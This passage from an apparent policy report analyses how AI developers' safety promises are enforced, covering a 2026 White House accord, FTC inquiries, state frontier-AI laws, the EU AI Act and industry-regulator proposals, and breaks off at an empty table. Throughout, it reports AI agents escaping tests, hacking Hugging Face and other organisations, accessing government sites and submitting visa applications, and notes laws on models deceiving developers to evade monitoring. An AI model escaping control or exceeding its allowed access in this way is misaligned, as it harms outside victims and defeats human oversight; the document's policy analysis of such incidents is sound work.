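Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic also founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum* announcement, membership was open to companies that develop frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to safety and help with joint projects. The Forum could in principle reject a careless company. But companies don't need to be members to train or sell models, so exclusion would harm them far less than expulsion from FINRA harms a stockbroker.

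Sixteen companies made more specific promises around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *AI leaders pledge responsible tech development* (2024) reported that each would publish a safety framework setting out how it would test its models and what it would do when they proved dangerous. The companies also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. But they hadn't agreed on a common definition of the thresholds, according to Tech Monitor, so two companies could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

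*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on their public disclosures, using a rubric based on the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model, with an average of 17% and 11 scores of zero. A zero means that outsiders had no way to check whether a company kept its promise. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, because the company may guard its weights well and say little about how.

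A company can also change its promises. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged in its safety framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote the framework and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is defensible, since a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals overtake it. But deception law mainly punishes companies for breaking promises still in force, so a company that expects to break one can often avoid punishment by rewriting it first.

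### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is named after "super intelligence", the term Trump wants the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The heads of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), xAI (Elon Musk) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. The table lists the accord's four "layers of controls and audits" and some of the decisions it leaves open.

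| Layer | What each company agreed to do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and what result should stop a release |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | What happens if managers overrule the team |
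| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Who chooses the auditor, and what standard it applies |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems | What happens if the directors do nothing |

The accord sets no deadline, names no enforcer and contains no penalty. It also lacks a common standard, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to write one. The internal team and the auditor report to the company's directors, and the accord doesn't require anyone to pass serious findings to a public authority. The chance of referral (h) in the deterrence condition therefore depends entirely on the company.

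Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would instead have required the head of a company's compliance group to tell the government when managers overruled the group. That duty might have mattered at OpenAI. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team in the same position could take its warning to the board, but nobody would have to tell the government.

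### The arguments over the accord

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Zuckerberg welcomed the commitment by every major American lab to several layers of audit and review. That is an achievement for an industry whose leaders disagree about how fast to proceed. A statute would have taken longer to negotiate, and its technical details could soon have been out of date.

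Voluntary standards can also gain legal force without a new statute. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that customers and government buyers could write the accord's controls into contracts, and that insurers and courts could treat them as normal care. This could affect companies that never signed. The nuclear utilities' insurer, NEIL, gives INPO much of its power in a similar way. But NEIL can use a grade that INPO produces after weeks of inspection, while an AI insurer would learn from the accord only that a company had agreed to have "robust" controls.

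Critics object mainly to what the accord leaves out. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it doesn't settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, much as the 2023 commitments didn't specify who would audit the companies. Mark Warner, the Senate Intelligence Committee's vice chairman, said Trump wasn't taking the dangers of AI seriously. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start".

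Free riding is another problem. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had joined the 2023 and 2024 pledges. The accord declares that "every company" training and deploying frontier models should have the four layers, but the FTC can't hold a company to a promise it never made.

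The signatories would also find it hard to discipline one another. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that the signatories' regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The chemical makers' association worried about similar problems when punishing its members. Unless the government protects such meetings, the companies may prefer standards that are too general to exclude anyone.

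Maxwell and colleagues showed that an industry may also offer voluntary measures to head off a stricter law. The accord leaves room for legislation only in the remark that "over time, it may make sense" to turn its steps into law. If the signatories hoped to avoid a law, they hadn't succeeded by December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Supporters of a federal bill on frontier AI were already revising it.

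### The government's Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a group called the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group would consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, among others. Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, senior defence official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

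The Force adopted its charter on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That week, its leaders warned AI companies that they wouldn't tolerate late incident reports, inadequate repairs or a failure to take responsibility. They didn't say what would happen to a company that ignored the warning. The meeting didn't cover any new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton took joint charge of a working group on the accord, and Michael was to build a system for companies to report hacks and other problems. The Force has until about mid-February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI.

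On 12 November, Michael told the group that he had made progress on national standards for reporting incidents, as CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported. Clayton was still working with the signatories on common standards and thought more companies might join, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

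No signatory seems to have announced an auditor or a board committee under the accord by the start of December. Two months is a short time to arrange an outside audit, and Crowell & Moring notes that many AI developers already have internal safety teams. But the accord sets no deadline, so it is unclear when a company that has done nothing would be in breach of its pledge.

### What the FTC could do

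The FTC has the most obvious power to enforce the companies' promises. On 30 September, the day after the signing, a spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The accord didn't prompt the inquiry. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said the FTC had taken early steps before July.

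In October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. The subpoenas covered recent incidents in which the companies' AI systems had entered corporate and government computers without permission, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which it would need to compare what the companies had told the public with what they did.

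The accord would give the FTC a few promises it could act on. A company that claimed to have an independent auditor when it had none would be much like a business that falsely claimed Safe Harbor membership. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls weren't "robust", or that it should already have hired an auditor when nobody had set a deadline. A first violation would still usually lead to an order rather than a fine.

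The FTC can also act against an unfair practice even when a company has broken no promise, though Ferguson once took a narrow view of this power. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he argued that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretched the agency's authority. Ferguson has since suggested that AI companies should be liable for harm their products cause. The two positions are compatible, because no customer is misusing the product when an AI system enters somebody else's computer during its maker's own test. But the victims so far have mostly been companies and government agencies, so the FTC may struggle to prove the consumer injury that an unfairness case requires.

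Zweifel-Keegan thinks consumer protection law covers what a company's AI systems do on their own, while criminal hacking law may not. Hacking offences generally require intent, and a company may not have intended its AI systems to break in.

Arnold & Porter say the SEC could also act under securities law if a public company departed from its commitments so far that it had materially misled investors. This may soon apply to more of the signatories, because Anthropic has prepared to sell shares to the public. But securities law mostly requires a company to tell investors about its risks, not to reduce them. According to Basu, Anthropic already warns in its draft prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

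Whether any agency uses these powers may depend on the president. Trump has said he will "only encourage AI", and that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies can rein things in if necessary. The Indian Express describes Ferguson's FTC as aligned with Trump's priorities, though it has pursued cases against Meta and Amazon.

Trump has also been close to some of the companies. Lau and colleagues report that when Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over a personal scandal, Trump lobbied the directors, who reinstated Huang 11 days later. The episode was unrelated to the accord, but it involved a signatory's board, and the accord relies on independent directors to make sure that problems get fixed.

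Ferguson's two jobs create another difficulty. The Force wants companies to report problems early, while the FTC is investigating two of the same companies over such problems. A company's lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible through Michael's system unless the government promises to keep the reports from the FTC, but that promise would remove one of the few threats behind the accord.

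### Voluntary review before release

The government had already tried to learn about new models before their release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a clearinghouse for information on AI and cybersecurity and called for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The order encourages developers to give the government and certain infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

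The review could raise the chance of detecting a dangerous model (p), because government testers may know about threats that a company's staff don't. But participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can opt out. The review could also come too late for some risks. In several incidents the FTC is investigating, AI systems escaped from tests their makers were running, and such tests can take place long before the last 30 days.

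Outsiders also had trouble judging how the review worked. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models and argued that the public must be able to oversee the reviewers. The government has good reasons to classify tests of dangerous capabilities, but it could publish the procedure and the consequences of failing without revealing the test questions. Developers would then know what they had to do to pass.

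### Why forceful intervention can be a poor backstop

The federal government can act much more forcefully when it wants to. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to temporarily disable two of its models. Taking a product away from paying customers hurts a company more than receiving a warning letter does, and few FTC orders take effect so abruptly.

Export controls govern who may receive a technology. They aren't designed to punish a company for neglecting its safety framework, and a careful developer with a powerful model may be as exposed to them as a careless one. A penalty deters carelessness only to the extent that careful companies are less likely to face it. The deterrence condition leaves this out because it assumes that a company that complies faces no penalty.

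Suppose a developer can save $20 million by skipping safety tests. If it skips them, there is a 10% chance that the government will suddenly impose restrictions that cost it $500 million. If it runs them, the chance is still 8%, because officials are worried mainly about the model's power or about foreign users. Testing therefore reduces the developer's expected loss from restrictions by only $10 million, from $50 million to $40 million, so it skips the tests.

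Now suppose an agency imposes a $200 million penalty on 15% of the companies that skip the tests and, by mistake, on 1% of those that run them. The average penalty is $30 million for companies that skip the tests and $2 million for those that run them. Running the tests now saves the developer $28 million on average, so it runs them, even though the penalty is less than half as large as before.

Improvised action has other weaknesses. If the government hasn't said in advance what will trigger it, a developer can't plan to avoid it. If officials haven't set a condition for lifting it, the developer may find lobbying more effective than fixing a safety problem. The next administration may not use the same power. A single drastic measure also lacks the graduated steps in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid.

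An emergency power is still worth having because officials may need to stop the use of a model that is doing serious harm before they can investigate, just as the NRC needs the power to close a nuclear plant. But the NRC also licenses and inspects plants, so an operator knows much of what it must do to avoid a shutdown.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

A series of incidents in 2026 showed how well the existing arrangements worked. All of them involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little human help. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible.

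Other disclosures took longer. On 30 July, Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic later disclosed a fourth case and that Meta also reported a testing incident. In late September, OpenAI disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with several government websites, including those of the SEC and the Census Bureau. Keith reports that OpenAI said the models accessed only public information and didn't compromise the systems.

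CNA reports that companies often disclosed such incidents weeks or months after they happened, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. The public learned of these incidents from victims, researchers and the companies, and the government doesn't appear to have found any of them first. An agency that depends on these sources will miss an incident if the victim doesn't notice it and the developer keeps quiet.

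No authority seems to have penalised a company over these incidents by the start of December. The FTC's inquiry was still open, and the agency didn't say whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the inquiry. According to Stan, the Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, but that case doesn't seem to have led to a sanction either.

The lack of a penalty does not yet prove that the FTC won't act. The violations NERC was handling in 2012 were almost a year old on average, even though NERC had clear rules and experienced staff. The delays in disclosure are more troubling, because the accord gives a company no deadline for reporting a similar incident today.

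After the incidents, OpenAI postponed its newest model over safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Both delays are substantial sacrifices, and OpenAI chose them after intense public criticism, without an order from any agency. But it can also decide when to end them.

Shorouk News reports that in November the Force's members urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months. It says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report incidents. In *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, Geller describes the relief as meant for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. CNA also reports that the Force discussed letting operators of critical infrastructure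 report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

Who gets the relief matters a good deal. Suppose reporting an incident would cost an AI developer $30 million in legal fees and lost business. If it stays quiet, there is a 40% chance that somebody else will discover the incident, which would cost it $50 million. Silence therefore costs $20 million on average, so the developer doesn't report. It would report if legal relief cut the cost of reporting to $15 million. It would also report if it faced an additional $50 million penalty when a concealed incident was discovered, because the average cost of silence would then be $40 million.

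Either policy leads the developer to report, but they have opposite effects on prevention. Relief lowers the developer's expected cost of an incident from $20 million to $15 million, so it has less reason to prevent the next one. With the penalty, the developer pays $30 million, so it has more reason to prevent the next one.

Relief for victims avoids most of this problem, because the developer whose agents caused the damage would remain liable. Victims with less to fear from regulators might also report more attacks, including some that the developers responsible haven't noticed or disclosed. But they might spend a little less on their own defences, which is a reason to limit the relief to companies that had taken reasonable precautions.

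## Laws that hold AI companies to their own safety frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require AI developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. Only California's law was in force by December 2026. These laws resemble Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency has to approve the company's rules first. The European Union imposes safety duties directly through its AI Act and offers companies a voluntary code for meeting them.

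### Three similar state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer's framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, the use of outside testers, and the dangers of models used only inside the company. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious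 crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reuse much of the wording of California's law. The table shows where the three laws differ.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Large frontier developers | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Large frontier developers |
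| Other main duties | Publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of internal risks, protect employees who report dangers | Publish the same reports and summaries, file a disclosure statement every two years, pay a share of the regulator's costs | All of California's duties, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a share of the costs and a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
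| Deadline if someone is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Who can sue over a breach | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
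| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most duties, 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits |

New York's law was originally tougher. Its maximum penalties had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final version also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments in March 2026.

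Under all three laws, a company below the revenue threshold that trains a frontier model must report critical safety incidents, but the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### What an attorney general must prove

Larkspur, a hypothetical large developer, commits in its framework to running a model only on computers cut off from the internet if the model solves more than 20% of a named set of hacking tasks. A new model solves 35%, but the managers leave it connected for a month because they are behind schedule.

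California's attorney general would have to prove that SB 53 covers Larkspur, that the framework contained this promise at the time, and that the model scored above 20% and stayed connected. He wouldn't have to show that the model harmed anyone or that Larkspur meant to deceive the public. Unlike Section 5 of the FTC Act, SB 53 doesn't require proof that the broken promise mattered to consumers, and it allows a penalty for a first violation.

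Detecting the breach would be harder than proving it, because Larkspur holds the test results and the network records. The three laws don't create inspectors with a right to enter the company. An employee might report the breach, and California and Illinois protect safety staff who do. An attorney general can also demand documents, but first needs some reason to suspect Larkspur.

Suppose the framework promises only "safeguards appropriate to the model's abilities". The attorney general would have to prove that an internet connection was inappropriate, and Larkspur could find experts to testify that its monitoring was good enough. Or the framework might be precise but weak, with a threshold of 90%, in which case Larkspur would have kept its promise because the model scored 35%.

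As under Safe Harbor, a company therefore takes on more legal risk by making a strict, precise promise than a loose one. The state laws reduce the problem by requiring companies to write something on all ten subjects, and New York requires the description to be "in detail". New York's new office can also issue rules to implement the law, which might specify how much detail is enough. But none of the laws sets a minimum threshold or lets an agency reject a weak framework.

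There is a good argument for leaving companies this freedom. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out that specific rules are easier to enforce but can quickly become outdated, and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices. They recommend starting with general principles and making the rules more specific over time. They also want regulators and outside parties to closely monitor how companies apply the principles, and governments to build expertise urgently. California's law gives companies this freedom with little of the close oversight.

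Larkspur could also raise its threshold to 40% before running the model, without anyone's permission. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the model could finish its run before the public learned of the change. Having to justify changes publicly may discourage the most embarrassing ones, but it wouldn't have stopped a developer from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

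### Incidents that may not count

The reporting deadlines apply only to a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define narrowly. The theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. The only other category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

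The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may not meet this definition. Nobody is known to have died, and there is no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. California could argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI could answer that the agents were taking a test, and the state could reply that the test wasn't meant to make them deceive the company. This ambiguity is a weakness in a law meant to give the government early warning.

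The deadlines also start only when the company learns of an incident. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack the day after tracing it to its own agents, so a 72-hour deadline would not have shortened the week it spent unaware. A company that monitors its agents poorly will have fewer incidents to report because it will discover fewer.

The public can't yet tell how well reporting works, because the reports are exempt from public records laws. California must publish anonymised totals each year from 1 January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029.

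### What the Illinois audits add

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework and meets the law's publication requirements. Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls this the first such requirement in an American state AI law. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and must see all the material it reasonably needs, without redactions. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

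The auditor's report must assess the developer's internal controls and describe any material departure from the law's requirements, including the duty to comply with the framework. The developer must publish a redacted copy and send one to the attorney general within 30 days of receiving the report. An auditor who found Larkspur's internet connection would have to record it, so the state would learn of the breach without a whistleblower. In the deterrence condition, the audit raises the chance of detection (p), and the duty to hand over the report brings the chance of referral (h) close to one for anything the auditor writes down.

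Redactions could undo part of this. A company may remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, probably including the results of a hacking test. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, so the attorney general at least knows where to ask questions.

The developer also chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the following year. TRUSTe, a privacy certifier that was also paid by the companies it certified, skipped checks on them. The auditor measures the developer only against the developer's own framework, so a developer with a 90% threshold could pass every year. Some other proposals give licensed assessors a job closer to judging whether the threshold itself is safe.

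### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the developers have promised to do so. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them from 2 August 2026.

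Independent experts wrote a code of practice, published in July 2025, on how companies can comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Developers who follow the safety chapter write a framework and share it with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. Signing is voluntary, and the code does not replace the law or exempt anyone from it, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral.

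Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI agreed only to the safety chapter. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission that they meet them in some other adequate way. Signatories can demonstrate compliance more easily by pointing to the code, and the Commission takes their commitments into account when setting fines.

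A weak framework also protects a company less in Europe than in California. If Larkspur set its threshold at 90% and a dangerous model scored 35%, California could not punish Larkspur for breaking a promise. The European Commission could still argue that Larkspur had failed to reduce a serious risk, but it would have to prove that the safeguards were inadequate, a difficulty in enforcing any general principle.

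The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access to a model. Before August it could only ask companies to cooperate. In May, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, but Anthropic had made no such offer after four or five meetings about its Mythos model.

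### Small fines and large companies

The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. OpenAI's finance chief said its annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. A company with that revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty under SB 53, about every 26 minutes. The EU's maximum of 3% of revenue would be $600 million.

If Larkspur had that revenue and saved $10 million by leaving its model connected, SB 53 wouldn't deter it even if a lawsuit were certain. The European fine would deter it even if the chance of being fined were only one in twenty, because the expected penalty would be $30 million. The attorney general might find more than one violation of SB 53, for example if Larkspur also lied about following its framework, but it would take ten violations for the fines to match the $10 million Larkspur saved.

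SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million "per violation" and doesn't mention days. NERC's maximum was also $1 million originally, but it applied to each day of a violation, so a power company could face up to $30 million for a violation that lasted 30 days.

The laws may still influence companies through bad publicity. For example, a developer preparing to sell shares would not want a court to find that it ignored its own safety rules. But Larkspur would weigh that embarrassment much as it did before the law, except that an official finding is harder to dismiss than a critic's complaint.

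None of the state laws sets a staffing level for enforcement. If ten large developers each released six models a year and sent quarterly summaries of their internal risks, a state would receive 60 model reports and 40 summaries a year, which a few analysts could read. Checking whether they were true would take people who can run the tests, and those people can earn far more at the companies. Regulators in New York and Illinois can pay for staff because those states charge developers for the cost of administering the law, but SB 53 creates no such charge.

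California sued OpenAI even though the state also has a financial reason to be lenient with AI companies. They brought the state $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

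Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) said he was also asking about other cybersecurity incidents. A subpoena doesn't mean investigators have found a violation, as Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes.

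Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. His office counts the attack as one of at least 80 incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)).

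SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when the agents attacked, but press accounts of the suit don't mention a claim under it. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta relies on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law. He wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its models, secure its testing environments and, according to the Associated Press, give up profits from the risky practices.

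These older laws have practical advantages over SB 53, which provides only for a civil penalty. A court applying them could order OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, and Bonta doesn't need to find a precise promise in OpenAI's framework. The Unfair Competition Law's penalty is $2,500 per violation, but 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for one, and the total could be much larger if the court counts each misled user separately. California's first large suit over a frontier developer's testing seems to rest on these older laws, though SB 53 may still help the state in a later case.

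Other states have acted under general laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without outside oversight. At least eight states had already sued the company over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users, but those suits do not concern its safety framework.

### Brussels asks questions

The AI Office sent its first binding requests for information in late August, less than a month after its powers took effect. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers in one set of requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

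On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escaped agents, asking how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)).

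Virkkunen said that enforcement always starts with questions and that investigations could follow. As of the start of December, the Commission doesn't seem to have opened a formal investigation into the incidents or fined anyone under the AI Act. Four months is too short a time to conclude that it won't. It has fined Elon Musk's X under a different law, the Digital Services Act, despite complaints from Washington that the EU treats American companies unfairly (The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026)). That fine is some evidence that the Commission will accept a political fight, though ordering the withdrawal of a leading American AI model would probably cause a bigger one.

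### Could Washington override the states?

The state laws could stop applying before anyone pays a penalty under them. Congress can override, or "preempt", state law, and SB 53 by its own terms doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A president can't repeal a state law by order, but federal agencies can challenge it in court. Bonta's office says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

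Companies reasonably object to following different rules in every state, although these three laws are similar enough to reduce that burden. The effect of a federal law on enforcement would depend on whether it set a minimum or a maximum standard. If Congress chose a ten-day deadline as a minimum standard, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. A maximum standard would cancel the shorter deadline, and if Congress also gave no agency the power to punish violations, the companies would no longer face any enforcer.

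In November, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the main federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, to set a national minimum that would override only less strict state laws, Lau and colleagues report, citing Politico. Her version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to overcome a veto.

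An attempt in Congress to cancel penalties under the state laws can weaken those laws while it is pending, even if it later fails. If a company thinks there is a 40% chance that Congress will cancel a penalty before the company has to pay, its expected penalty falls by 40%, and it has a reason to drag out the case.

California can also let a developer report incidents under a federal standard, including one set out only in guidance, if it is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that opts into the federal standard and then breaks it violates SB 53. If the Super Intelligence Force publishes strict enough guidance on reporting, California could therefore penalise a company that chose to report under that guidance and then ignored it, even if the federal government never does.

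## Supervised industry bodies and licensed assessors for AI

California, New York and Illinois can punish an AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but none of them can reject a framework for being too weak. Two kinds of proposal would have private organisations decide whether developers' safety measures are adequate. One kind would create a single industry-funded body, supervised by a federal agency, to write and enforce rules for every frontier developer, as FINRA does for stockbrokers under the SEC. The other would have the government license competing organisations, called licensed assessors, to evaluate each developer's safeguards. Congress had adopted neither design by December 2026.

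### A FINRA for AI

Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, blamed competition for weak safety measures. A developer that spends longer on tests releases its model later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to fund the next one. If the same rules bound every developer, a careful company would no longer fall behind. An antitrust exemption would let rivals agree on those rules.

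In April 2026, he proposed giving this job to the Frontier Model Forum, which every major lab except xAI had already joined. In his example, if a model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk, the developer must run further tests and deal with any danger they reveal before release. If the developer releases the model without doing so, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum does nothing, the supervising agency can sue.

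Similar plans soon followed. In June, Google published a paper proposing its version, which it called a "FARO". On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision and told Axios he wanted it running by the end of the year. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The table compares these plans, using the more detailed version that Thomas published at the end of July. It treats Google's and Hassabis's plans together, as does the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

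| | Thomas | Google and Hassabis | Treasury-backed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
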